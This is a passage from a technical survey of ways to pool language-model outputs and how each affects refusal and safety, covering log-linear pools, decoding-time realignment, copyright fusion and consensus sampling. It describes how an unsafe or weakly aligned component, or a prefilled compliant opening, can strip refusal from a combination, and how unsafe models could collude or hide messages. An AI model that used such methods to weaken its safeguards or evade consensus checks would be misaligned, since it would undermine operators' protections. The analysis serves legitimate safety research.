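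In the third case, someone has removed refusal from one of the five components. Four components at +3 and one at −3 average to +1.8, so the pool refuses 86% of the time and complies about three times as often as an intact component. The arithmetic mixture refuses 77% of the time.

The log-linear pool does better here only because the altered model is not too extreme. If that model's log-odds of refusal were −12, or about six refusals in a million attempts, it would cancel out the other four and the pool would refuse only 50% of the time. The arithmetic mixture could never fall below 76%, because the four intact models supply that much by themselves. A test with a few hundred prompts would probably find no refusals from a model at −12 and very few from one at −6, yet the log-linear pool would refuse 50% of the time with the model at −12 and 77% with the one at −6.

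### The weight at which refusal falls to one half

Suppose a pool has two components, a safe one with refusal log-odds of +a and an unsafe one with −c. If the safe model has weight w, the pooled log-odds are

wa − (1 − w)c

The pool refuses half the time when this is zero, which happens at

w = c/(a + c)

Models at +3 and −3 balance at equal weights, but the threshold moves if the two affinities differ in size. If the unsafe model is at −2, the safe one needs a weight of only 0.4, so two safety experts among the five components in the dilution example would bring refusal up to one half. If the unsafe model is at −6, the safe one needs two-thirds of the weight.

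The more strongly the models disagree, the more abruptly refusal changes around this point. Raising the safe model's weight from 0.5 to 0.6 increases refusal from 50% to 65% when the models are at +3 and −3, and from 50% to 88% when they are at +10 and −10. With greedy decoding and only two options, refusal switches from never to always at the threshold.

Prompts have different thresholds, so an average over many prompts can change gradually even if the response to each one switches abruptly. Mitchell and colleagues tuned one copy of Llama-2-7B only for helpfulness and another only for harmlessness, then varied the weights on the two tilts. Helpfulness and the share of harmful responses, both judged by GPT-4, traded off smoothly.

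### Adding tilts instead of averaging them

Averaging causes the dilution, so one remedy is to multiply the base by every tilt at full strength, which adds the shifts in log-odds. The combined model then receives the safety expert's full shift of 5 and refuses 95% of the time instead of 27%.

*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) derives the general formula, which allows each tilt its own multiplier. It raises each component's probability to the multiplier on its tilt, and the base's probability to 1 minus the sum of the multipliers. With five tilts at full strength, each component has an exponent of 1 and the base has an exponent of −4. The components' exponents sum to 5, and including the base brings the total to 1 but adds a negative exponent. This is therefore no longer a pool with non-negative weights that sum to 1, so the earlier bound on pooled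 risk does not apply.

Adding also preserves damage at full strength, as these calculations for five components show:

| Base log-odds | Effect of tuning | Refusal with tilts averaged | Refusal with tilts added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +3 | None | 95% | 95% |
| +3 | Every component loses 1 | 88% | 12% |
| −2 | One component gains 5 | 27% | 95% |
| +3 | One component loses 6 | 86% | 5% |

In the second row, five specialists that each still refuse 88% of the time combine into a model that refuses 12% of the time. In the last row, a single component that doesn't refuse removes refusal from the whole combination. Adding tilts is therefore better than averaging them only if nothing but safety tuning has changed refusal. Averaging shrinks every component's tilt, which limits the harm from a bad component but also weakens the effect of a good one.

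Wang and colleagues propose an intermediate choice, a "sharpened" pool that allows any positive or negative weights and fits them to a small set of examples scored by a trusted measure. A negative weight reverses a component's influence, which can help when that component favours worse answers. They also show, for a simplified two-answer problem, that adding more models stops improving accuracy when the models' errors are correlated. Models from the same base probably make many of the same errors.

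### Changing the strength of alignment after training

Decoding-time realignment (DeRa), the main proposal of Liu and colleagues, pools an aligned model with its reference, giving the aligned model weight λ and the reference weight 1 − λ. The pool is the reference multiplied by the aligned model's tilt to the power λ, or e^(λr(y)/β). This is the ideal model for a KL penalty of β/λ, so a λ of one half doubles the penalty without retraining. A λ above 1 weakens the penalty and gives the reference a negative weight.

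In practice, DeRa combines the two models' logits at each token, which only approximates a pool over complete responses. The experiments tested how good the approximation is:

- For summaries of Reddit posts, Liu and colleagues trained a model with β at 0.1 and used DeRa to imitate penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01. Another language model judged the summaries, and DeRa's win rates generally agreed with those of models retrained at each penalty. Both showed that a weaker penalty than the original gave better summaries. On a second measure, how often a model gave higher probability to the summary that people preferred, the gap between DeRa and retraining widened as λ rose above 1.
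- For the chat model Zephyr-7B, DeRa suggested that a λ of 0.5 would cost little quality. A model retrained at the corresponding penalty scored 7.23 out of 10 on a conversation benchmark, against 7.37 for the original.
- In a task that required rewriting arguments without adding anything, a very low λ let the model invent content. A λ of 2 fixed this, but at 5 the model copied the arguments word for word and became incoherent.

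Liu and colleagues prompted Zephyr-7B for instructions on making a fake credit card. The reference model alone gave instructions, and the aligned model alone gave advice against it. With λ at 10, the pool produced a garbled warning. With λ at one-sixth, it produced a statement that it did not condone crime, followed by a general overview of the process. This last output resembles the hedged but harmful answer that a log-linear pool can favour, though it is only one response to one prompt. Developers of many open-weight models publish both an aligned model and its reference, so anyone can weaken refusal this way without training.

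Later results with λ at 2 were mixed. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, compared DeRa with the fully aligned model on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts. DeRa raised the win rate from 26.2% to 36.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.5% to 58.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, but lowered it from 15.6% to 9.9% for the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. Zhu and colleagues also trained a single model to match the pooled distribution, which removes the need to run two.

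Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026) extended the method to diffusion models in *DeRaDiff*. Each denoising step draws from a Gaussian distribution, so the pooled step has an exact formula. They aligned the image generator SDXL at six penalty strengths, from 500 to 10,000, and used each version to imitate the others.

For λ between 0 and 1, DeRaDiff's average error was below 0.5% of the mean score on all three measures of image quality and fit to the prompt. This figure overstates the method's precision, because the scores hardly differed between penalties. On PickScore, for example, the versions scored between 0.2273 and 0.2314. When Manujith and colleagues used the version with a penalty of 2,000 to imitate the one with 500, which requires a λ of 4, the score fell by 0.0070, although the two versions actually differed by 0.0040. The method was more useful in the other direction. The version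 with a penalty of 500 produced images that showed signs of exploiting the reward, and applying a λ of one quarter to it recovered much of the detail and style of the version with 2,000. Each alignment run this replaces would have taken about 336 GPU-hours.

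## Pooling token by token and pooling whole outputs

A language model chooses one token at a time, so there are two ways to apply the log-linear pool. A token-level pool multiplies the components' next-token probabilities, renormalises them, picks a token and repeats. A response-level pool multiplies the probabilities of complete responses and normalises once. With the same two models and the same pooling weights, the pool can refuse 50% of the time under one method and 99% under the other.

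Language models are usually pooled token by token, because pooling whole responses requires a normalising constant that sums over every possible response, and *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* points out that there are infinitely many. The token-level constant sums over only the vocabulary.

### What renormalising at every token changes

The difference between the two pools follows from their definitions. Take a response y with L tokens. At each position, add up the weighted geometric means of the components' probabilities over all possible next tokens, given the text so far, and call the totals z₁ to z_L. Each total is the components' affinity for that one token. The token-level pool divides by it at every step, so it gives y the probability G(y)/(z₁ × z₂ × … × z_L). The response-level pool gives y the probability G(y)/Z. Therefore

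response-level probability = token-level probability × (z₁ × z₂ × … × z_L)/Z

Affinities shrink as the components disagree more, so their product penalises responses that pass through points of disagreement. The response-level pool keeps this penalty, while the token-level pool divides it out and so gives these responses more weight than the response-level pool does. The two pools are identical if the product is the same for every response.

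The response-level pool can also be described one token at a time. It multiplies the geometric mean of the components' probabilities for each candidate token by the affinity of their distributions over everything that could follow. A token-level pool leaves out the affinity, so it can select a token after which the components' distributions soon diverge.

### Two refusal rates from the same models

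Suppose the first token shows whether a response will refuse, and the rest of the response stays consistent with it. In an invented example, one model starts a refusal with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05. With equal weights, the geometric mean is √(0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.218 for both refusal and compliance, so the token-level pool refuses half the time.

Now suppose the models word their refusals alike, with an affinity of 0.9, but give different compliant answers, with an affinity of 0.01. The response-level pool multiplies 0.218 by 0.9 for refusal and by 0.01 for compliance, so it refuses 99% of the time. It is also much closer to the two models. Its weighted sum of KL divergences, which a KL barycenter minimises, is 1.62, whereas the token-level pool's is at least 3.19.

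Small disagreements at each token are enough to bring the affinity over a whole answer down to 0.01. An affinity of 0.955 at every token does this in 100 tokens. Long answers therefore lose weight under a response-level pool even when the models agree fairly well. If the affinity were 0.98 at every later token, whether the response refuses or complies, a pool choosing between a 20-token refusal and a 300-token answer would refuse 99.7% of the time.

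The effect reverses when compliant answers are more alike than refusals. Swapping the two affinities in the example makes the response-level pool refuse 1% of the time, while the token-level pool still refuses 50%. This could happen with two models that share a pretrained base but had separate safety tuning. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two chat models from different developers on 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. If two models always refused and used these openings with these probabilities, the affinity of their refusals would be at most 0.37. With an affinity of 0.9 for compliance, the response-level pool in the example would then refuse at most 29% of the time.

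### Getting closer to the response-level pool

*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* compares the two pools using GPT-2 with two openings, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". The aim was to find people who are both. A search guided by the token-level product collected 200 completions, which were then scored under both pools. The response-level scores correlated strongly (0.958) with the probabilities GPT-2 gave them after "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation for the token-level scores was 0.090, not statistically distinguishable from zero.

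The token-level pool gave too much weight to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". Generic first words such as "a" and "my" are likely after either opening, so the pool favoured them regardless of what came next.

The paper's method, sequential Monte Carlo, approximates the response-level pool by generating several responses in parallel. It extends each response with a token drawn from the token-level pool and multiplies that response's weight by z. From time to time, it copies high-weight responses and drops low-weight ones. Using more parallel responses brings the result closer to the true response-level pool. For the log-linear pool, closer approximations mostly came with higher accuracy on tasks such as sorting words.

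None of those tasks involved refusal. Most of the experiments used ten parallel responses, which could be too few for refusal. If the token-level pool starts a refusal only 1% of the time, ten independent draws will include one in about 10% of runs, and the other 90% will have no refusal to upweight.

### Safety tuning acts mostly on the first few tokens

When a safe and an unsafe model are pooled, how much token-by-token pooling differs from whole-output pooling depends on where in a response safety tuning changed the probabilities. Qi and colleagues collected harmful answers to their 330 requests from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then measured the KL divergence between an aligned model and its pretrained version at each token of these answers. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, a pattern they call shallow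 safety alignment.

The first few words of a response can make an untuned model look safe, or a tuned one unsafe. The pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its response had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the figure fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with almost none of the requests on its own, but it produced harmful text 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer to continue, and 57.0% of the time when given the first 40.

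There are several explanations. Qi and colleagues note that people who write example responses do not write refusals that begin with harmful text. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces harmful continuations for the reward to penalise. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, a 2025 paper, identifies the loss functions as the cause. Early tokens influence all later predictions, so the parameters behind them receive gradients from many terms of the loss.

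Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, argue that a model learns little from the later tokens of a refusal because a pretrained model can already continue a refusal once it has begun. They prove that if the model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its next-token probabilities is smaller than a constant times √(2ε), so training on near-certain tokens hardly changes the weights.

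They then tested two pretrained Llama models on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In both kinds of response, the probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the first positions and then levelled off. These measurements are consistent with the explanation but don't confirm the theorem's premise. Lyu and colleagues describe the evidence as a soft version of their assumption and argue that probabilities of around 0.5 are high for ordinary language. But when ε is 0.5, √(2ε) is 1, so the theorem guarantees no reduction in the gradient.

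Recent work has found that the depth of alignment varies with the training method:

- *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, published in 2026, measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers. Between tokens 20 and 100, standard direct preference optimisation (a form of preference alignment) averaged 3.3 across three models. A staged curriculum averaged 9.0.
- *SAVeR²* (2026) trained models to reason about safety before answering. On safety prompts, their KL divergence from the base stayed high throughout the response.
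- *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess a request before deciding whether to answer. The divergence between the aligned and unaligned versions was spread over the assessment, peaked near the token that announced the decision, and then faded.

Later fine-tuning also changes the first few tokens most, even when it is unrelated to safety. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless data and found that its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after training on dialogue summaries, to 15.4% after database queries and to 3.3% after mathematics. Adding a penalty that mainly kept the first five tokens close to the original model held all three rates at or below 3.2%. Gemma-7B-1.1-IT's rate hardly changed even without the penalty, going from 1.8% to at most 2.9%. A pool of specialists may therefore contain components whose inherited refusal has weakened in the first few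 tokens, where it matters most.

### When a pooled answer has begun to comply

If the safe model in a token-level pool is only shallowly aligned, it has most of its influence at the start of the response. Once the pool produces a compliant opening, the safe model's later predictions resemble those of its pretrained base, so it does much less to prevent further compliance.

A rough estimate can treat the rest of the answer as a single choice with equal affinities. If a safe model produces harmful text 42% of the time after five compliant tokens, and an unsafe model does so 95% of the time, pooling them equally gives harmful text 79% of the time. The 95% is invented, and a real pool would make many choices instead of one.

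Response-level pooling helps less than in the earlier example when the unsafe model is the pretrained base of the safe one, because their compliant answers are similar after the opening and the affinity for compliance may be far above 0.01. If the affinities for refusal and compliance are equal, both pools refuse 50% of the time. However, a low divergence at each token does not guarantee a high affinity, because small differences add up. For equal weights, the affinity is at least e^(−D/2), where D is the total KL divergence over the continuation. An average divergence of 0.1 per token over 100 tokens gives a D of 10 and a lower bound of only 0.007.

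The preference for generic openings could further weaken safety behaviour. If both models are likely to start by restating the question, a token-level pool may start that way too. The choice between refusing and complying then comes after the opening tokens, where safety tuning changed the model's predictions most.

Deeper alignment would let the safe component return the pool to a refusal after a harmful answer has begun. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests. In half of the training samples, the response started with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. This training increased the divergence from the base at later tokens and cut the rate of harmful continuations after five tokens from 42.1% to 2.8%. The model's win rate on a general chat benchmark fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Using 2.8% in the rough estimate above lowers the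 pool's rate of harmful text from 79% to 43%.

A model's internal activity may indicate harm that its next-token probabilities do not reflect. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted harmful answers with the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn. The model's internal activity at those tokens separated harmful from harmless text, more clearly the further the answer had gone. Activity at ordinary generated tokens gave a much weaker signal. A pool combines only output probabilities, so it cannot use this information directly.

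### A test with memorised text

The closest test of whether pooling removes a behaviour held by one component comes from copyright research, where the behaviour is reciting memorised text. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* gives an example in which two models are pooled over complete responses. Each model recites its own memorised text half the time and otherwise samples from a distribution they share. Neither model ever produces the other's text, so the pool produces neither text and is identical to the shared distribution.

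The CP-Δ rule takes too much computation to apply to whole responses from real language models. Abad, Donhauser and colleagues therefore tested the token-level version in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024). This version is an ordinary log-linear pool with both weights fixed at one half.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why token-level pooling can fail. Suppose the pool is partway through reciting a text that one model has memorised, and the next token has a probability of 0.99 under that model and 0.05 under the other. The geometric mean is 0.22 for that token and at most 0.10 for all the others combined, so the token-level pool continues the recital at least 69% of the time, and always does so under greedy decoding. A response-level pool would also multiply the recital's weight by the normaliser, which is at most 0.32, at every such step.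 Over 50 of these steps, this would shrink the weight by a factor of more than 10²⁴.

Abad and colleagues split each dataset into two sets of 3,000 examples and trained a separate model on each set for 50 epochs, enough for the models to memorise it. They used Llama-2-7B for mathematics abstracts and stories, and StarCoder-7B for code. Then they prompted the models with the beginnings of training examples and measured the longest exact copy in each output. The table gives the average length in characters among the worst 5% of cases, with a range covering the two sets:

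| | Python code | Mathematics abstracts | Stories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model trained on the texts | 1,394–1,470 | 1,398–1,571 | 1,142–1,316 |
| Model not trained on them | 43–45 | 31–42 | 23–26 |
| CP-Δ (fixed equal weights) | 273–285 | 163–342 | 31–37 |
| CP-Fuse (history-dependent weights) | 68–70 | 49–56 | 26–28 |

With fixed weights, the pool copied far less than the model that had memorised the texts. On stories, it copied about as little as the model that had never seen them. On code, it still copied passages about six times as long as the model that had never seen the code, and a plagiarism detector scored its worst outputs at 0.99 to 1.00 out of 1, the same as the memorising models'. Code may differ from stories because it offers fewer ways to continue, so the second model often gives the memorised token a fair probability too.

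Abad and colleagues' method, CP-Fuse, changes the pooling weights at every token according to the text generated so far, tracking how probable that text is under each of the two models. It scores a candidate next-token distribution against each model by adding the candidate's KL divergence from that model's next-token distribution to the log-ratio between the pool's probability for the text so far and the model's. It then chooses the distribution that minimises the larger of the two scores. The solution is a product of the two models' probabilities, each raised to a non-negative exponent. The software finds the exponents by grid search, and they need not sum to 1.

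Under CP-Fuse's balancing lemma, if the text so far is more probable under the first model, then either the text's expected log-probability after the next token is equal under both models, or the pool uses the second model alone for that token. A memorised passage quickly becomes much more probable under the model that memorised it, so CP-Fuse switches to the other model. Its plagiarism score on code was 0.03, and it did not reduce quality. Its code solved 47% of one set of programming problems, against 45% for fixed weights and 42–43% for the separate models, and story fluency was unchanged.

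CP-Fuse treats both models alike, which suits copyright protection because the operator wants neither model's memorised text. When one model is safe and the other unsafe, the operator wants to keep the safe model's behaviour and remove the unsafe model's. Once a refusal begins, the text is more probable under the safe model, so the balancing rule shifts weight to the unsafe one. Once a compliant answer begins, the rule shifts weight to the safe model, but that model may continue the harmful answer if its alignment is shallow.

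*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) combines a trusted model, trained only on openly licensed text, with a stronger model that may have memorised protected works. At each token, the method finds the distribution closest to the stronger model whose KL divergence from the trusted one stays within a budget. This distribution is again a weighted geometric mean of the two models' distributions, with a weight that changes from token to token. The divergences of successive tokens add up, so limiting their sum limits the divergence of the whole response. Unused budget carries over to later tokens. If the prompt looks memorised, the method reduces the budget at the start of the response, because copying usually begins early.

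He and colleagues compared methods at settings that removed at least 75% of the excess copying. With Llama 3.1 70B as the stronger model and a 1.8-billion-parameter trusted model, *Anchored Decoding* scored 0.53 for factual accuracy and 4.02 out of 5 for fluency, while CP-Fuse scored 0.20 and 3.21. The unequal pairing does not suit CP-Fuse, which its developers designed for two models of similar quality.

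A budget of this kind protects less well against harmful answers than against the copying of long passages, because copying requires a large divergence at many tokens, whereas switching from refusal to compliance may require it at only one. He and colleagues tried budgets from 0.1 to 20 per token. Suppose the trusted model would comply with a harmful request once in 1,000 times, and the first token of the response determines whether it complies. By my calculation, which treats the response as a single choice, the fused model could comply up to 22% of the time even with a budget of 1.

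### Images and denoising steps

Diffusion models can likewise be pooled in two ways, by combining either the distributions of finished images or the denoising steps that lead to them. In *ScoreFusion*, Liu and colleagues call the first a distribution-level barycenter, which is the normalised geometric mean. The second, a process-level barycenter, is defined over complete paths from noise to image. The method uses the process-level barycenter because finished-image probabilities are hard to compute. At each step, it takes a weighted average of the components' scores, which are the directions in which they would move the image.

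Liu and colleagues state that this average gives the exact process-level barycenter. Given the argument about normalisers, that seems to be true only if the components differ by the same total amount along every path, because averaging the directions is the counterpart of a token-level pool. Suppose one model pushes a value away from zero and the other pushes it back equally hard, with both pushes growing stronger further from zero. The pushes cancel in the average, but the models differ more at larger values, so the exact barycenter would pull the value towards zero.

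The practical test used two versions of the image generator SDXL. When prompted for "a photo of a mathematics scientist", one produced portraits of White men and the other portraits of East Asian women. ScoreFusion, weighting the two versions equally, produced many faces of ambiguous gender and ethnicity, which neither version would usually produce. Liu and colleagues scored 512 images from each method with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a description. On gender, the pooled portraits filled the gap between the two versions' clusters, whereas portraits from a model made by averaging the versions' weights formed two separate groups.

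They also varied the weights in steps of 0.2, starting from the same noise each time. The pooled portrait changed gradually from one component's type to the other's, but the merged model's portrait changed abruptly when the second component's share rose from 0.2 to 0.4.

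## Other pooling rules and their safety guarantees

The log-linear pool's risk bound is weakest when the component models disagree, and the pool's definition does not favour safe outputs over unsafe ones. Other pooling rules are designed specifically to limit risk when some of the models are unsafe and nobody knows which.

An arithmetic mixture gives little protection against an unsafe component. Its risk is the weighted average of the components' risks, so an unsafe component adds harm in proportion to its weight. If one of three equally weighted models always answers harmfully, the mixture does so at least a third of the time, however safe the other two are. But the harm that component adds is capped at its weight, and a log-linear pool has no such cap.

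### The median rule

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) starts from the difference between a mean and a median. If three models give a harmful output probabilities of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.9, the mean is 0.301 but the median is only 0.002. The median rule takes the median probability for every output, then divides by the sum of these medians so that the results sum to 1.

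How well this works depends on the overlap of the safe models. To calculate it, take the lowest probability that any safe model gives to each output and add these up over all outputs. The overlap is 1 if the safe models are identical and 0 if no output is possible under all of them. When the safe models are a majority,

risk of the median rule ≤ (sum of the safe models' risks) / (their overlap)

The proof uses the fact that the median at each output lies between the lowest and highest probabilities that the safe models assign to it. The medians therefore add up to at least the overlap, so normalising divides by at least that much. On the harmful outputs, each median is at most the sum of the safe models' probabilities. If two safe models each have a risk of 0.1% and their overlap is 0.5, the pooled model's risk is at most 0.4%, whatever the third model does.

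Kalai and colleagues treat the median as a preliminary example because nobody knows how to sample from it efficiently. Its safety guarantee also requires a majority of the models to be safe, and the bound depends on how much the safe models overlap, but the operator cannot tell which models are safe.

### Consensus sampling

Their main proposal, consensus sampling, has two settings: s, the number of models that the operator assumes are safe, and R, the maximum number of attempts. With k models, it works as follows:

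1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw a complete response from it.
2. Look up the probability that each model gives to this response. Divide the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all k.
3. Return the response with a probability equal to that ratio. Otherwise discard it and start again.
4. After R failed attempts, abstain, which means giving no answer.

Suppose k is 3 and s is 2, and a response has probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 under the three models. The two smallest average 0.025 and all three average 0.03, so the chance of acceptance is 0.025/0.03, or 83%. If the third probability were 0.40, the overall average would be 0.15 and the chance of acceptance only 17%. A response that just one model favours is therefore rarely accepted. When s equals k, the ratio is always 1 and the result is an arithmetic mixture.

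The guarantee is that

risk ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models)

The proof starts with a single attempt, where the chance of drawing a particular response is the average of its probabilities under all k models. Multiplying by the acceptance ratio replaces that average with the average of the s smallest probabilities, which cannot exceed the average over any fixed set of s models, including the s safest. Summing over all harmful responses, the chance that one attempt returns a harmful response is at most the average risk of the s safest models. For R attempts, the chance is at most R times that average.

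The proof assumes nothing about the remaining models. Kalai and colleagues also show that the procedure is equivalent to drawing R responses from the safe models alone and then returning one of them or none. The unsafe models can influence only that choice. When R is 5, there are six possible outcomes, so an unsafe model can pass at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of hidden information into the output.

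The abstention rate does depend on the models. It is (1 − T)^R, where T is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. With a safe majority, T is at least the safe models' overlap divided by s. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, T is at least 0.1, so the procedure abstains at most 59% of the time when R is 5. Guaranteeing a rate below 10% requires an R of 22, which also allows 22 times the safe models' risk.

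Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on steganography, the hiding of secret messages in ordinary-looking output. They used an image generator, Janus-Pro-7B, as three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its images. An arithmetic mixture would return such an image a third of the time. Across 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one attempt to zero with four. The test was easy because the two ordinary sources were the same model and so overlapped completely. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could be as high as 12%.

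### Permission to abstain

The earlier three-outcome example shows where the protection comes from. Model A refuses 98% of the time, model B complies openly 98% of the time, and each gives a hedged but harmful answer 1.99% of the time. With s at 1, the procedure always accepts the hedged answer, because the two models give it the same probability. It accepts a refusal or an openly compliant answer only about once in 4,900 draws, because one of the models almost never produces it. The following figures are calculations from the algorithm, not published results:

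| Attempts (R) | Abstains | Refuses | Complies openly | Hedged but harmful | Bound on hedged answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 98.0% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1.99% | 1.99% |
| 5 | 90.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 9.6% | 9.95% |
| 50 | 36.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 63.1% | 99.5% |
| No limit | 0% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99.0% | None |

With five attempts, the hedged answer appears 9.6% of the time, compared with 50% under the log-linear pool. But consensus sampling does not choose better answers. When it answers at all, it gives the hedged answer 99% of the time, and the risk is low only because it usually says nothing. Without a limit on attempts it would be far worse than the log-linear pool. (Its output would then follow the smaller-probability version of CP-Δ, the copyright rule.)

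Pools and merged models always produce an output. That output can be a refusal, but only if refusal has enough support from the component models, whereas abstention needs no support from any of them.

Kalai and colleagues prove that any rule that never abstains will make at least one output 1/T or more times as likely as it is on average under some set of s models. In the example, 1/T is about 50. The log-linear pool's worst factor is about 2,500, because it complies openly 25% of the time and model A does so 0.01% of the time.

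This limit matters when the operator doesn't know which model is safe. Someone who knows that A is safe can use A, and its higher refusal rate does no harm. People who merge a safety-tuned model with a mathematics model usually know which one had the safety tuning, but they want the other model's skills as well.

### Low overlap and shared faults

Abstaining is as good as refusing when a request is harmful, but it is a false refusal when the request is harmless, and such false refusals could be very common. In the last section's example, two models with an affinity of 0.955 at every token had a total affinity of 0.01 after 100 tokens. Overlap cannot exceed affinity, so with s at 1 and five attempts, consensus sampling would abstain at least 95% of the time, even if both models gave excellent answers.

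Kalai and colleagues call low overlap a crucial limitation. They cite experiments in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* in which even models trained by the same method overlapped little. Overlap should be higher for short, constrained outputs such as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas. For longer outputs, they suggest using several large models to generate hints for one small trusted model, which then writes the answer. An operator could also multiply every acceptance probability by a fixed factor, but this multiplies the risk bound by the same factor.

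The bound is also useful only if the safe models are very safe. Kalai (2025), in a talk also titled *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, estimated that jailbreaks might succeed against today's models about 5% of the time, and noted that a bound of ten times such a rate is a weak guarantee. The method is better suited to harms that a well-behaved model almost never causes, such as planting a hidden vulnerability in code.

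No rule based on agreement can catch a fault that all the models share. To get a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) past consensus sampling, an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than k − s models. Jailbreaks are harder to stop because some work on many models at once. Models fine-tuned from the same base model are especially likely to share faults.

Models from different developers are not fully independent either. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their accuracy. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated how much structure the responses of 38 models share by measuring how well each pair's responses to the same open-ended prompts compress together. On all ten benchmark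 families, pairs with less shared structure gave the same wrong answer less often, though the association was modest (mean partial correlation −0.216). Groups of five models chosen for this kind of diversity gave about 10% fewer wrong answers under majority vote than equally capable groups.

These studies measured wrong answers rather than harmful ones, but they suggest a tradeoff for consensus sampling. Models whose responses share little structure may be less likely to fail together, though their responses probably also overlap less, which makes the procedure abstain more often.

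### Reliable Consensus Sampling

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026) removed abstention in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*. Their method, Reliable Consensus Sampling, makes the same R attempts but keeps the rejected responses. If every attempt fails, it shortlists up to s responses with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each one, it adds up the k − s largest probabilities that the models give it, then returns the response with the highest total.

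The new risk bound is

R × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − T)^R × (risk of the fallback answer)

Cui and colleagues treat the second term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially as R grows, but this requires T to be reasonably large. In the three-outcome example with five attempts, (1 − T)^R is 0.90, so the fallback supplies 90% of answers. Refusal and open compliance have equal acceptance probabilities, so the fallback returns each about half the time if it breaks ties at random. By this calculation, the total rate of harmful answers is about 55%, slightly higher than the arithmetic mixture's 51%. The example lacks the safe majority that the method's guarantee assumes, but a very small T would cause the same problem even with one.

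The experiments in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* used probability distributions built from the outputs of three Qwen models on harmful requests. Altered versions of these distributions played the part of unsafe models. The "safe rate" is the share of all runs in which the final response came from a safe model, so every abstention lowers it. Subtracting the safe and abstention rates from 100% gives the share of answers from unsafe models:

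| | Safe rate | Abstains | Answer from an unsafe model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% |
| Reliable Consensus Sampling | 82.9% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Consensus sampling, unsafe models colluding | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% |
| Reliable Consensus Sampling, unsafe models colluding | 67.9% | 0% | 32.1% |

Reliable Consensus Sampling is clearly more useful, and a larger share of its answers come from safe models. But it also returns an unsafe model's answer about twice as often per request, which makes it worse for an operator who regards abstention as harmless. The measure is also based only on which model wrote a response, not on whether the response was harmful.

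Cui and colleagues add an optional feedback step. If someone later judges a response unsafe, the system finds the model that gave that response the highest probability and excludes it from similar tasks. This step identified unsafe models with around 90% accuracy, but it can only act after an unsafe response has gone out.

### When every component benefits

A different argument favours the log-linear pool. As described earlier, it can benefit every component by the measure used in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, the average log-probability that a component gives to the outputs, whereas an arithmetic mixture never can. A component's gain is

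(entropy of the component) − (entropy of the pool) − KL(pool ‖ component)

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so for a component to gain, the pool must be more concentrated than that component by more than the divergence between them. The proof that all components can gain at once uses components that share a likely default output and each have an unlikely output of their own. Pooling suppresses the unlikely outputs and concentrates probability on the default. For some other sets of components, no choice of weights benefits them all.

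This argument does not require the default to be safe. In the earlier example, two models shared a refusal but complied in different ways. Pooling raised the refusal rate from 60% to 99.8%, and both models benefited. If the models instead shared a harmful answer but worded their refusals differently, pooling would raise the rate of harmful answers from 60% to 99.8%, and both models would benefit by the same amount as before.

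## Experiments that pool model outputs

Few experiments have pooled safety-tuned language models, and several of these score answers with reward models instead of counting refusals. Still, they are a good test of the prediction that safety changes with the pooling weight.

### Pooled logits against averaged weights

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) made the first direct comparison of pooling and merging on safety. Its method, multi-objective decoding, multiplies each component's logits by its pooling weight, adds the results and picks the highest-scoring token. This is a token-level log-linear pool with greedy decoding. It extends the idea behind DeRa from one aligned model and its reference to several differently tuned models. The merged models were linear averages with the same weights.

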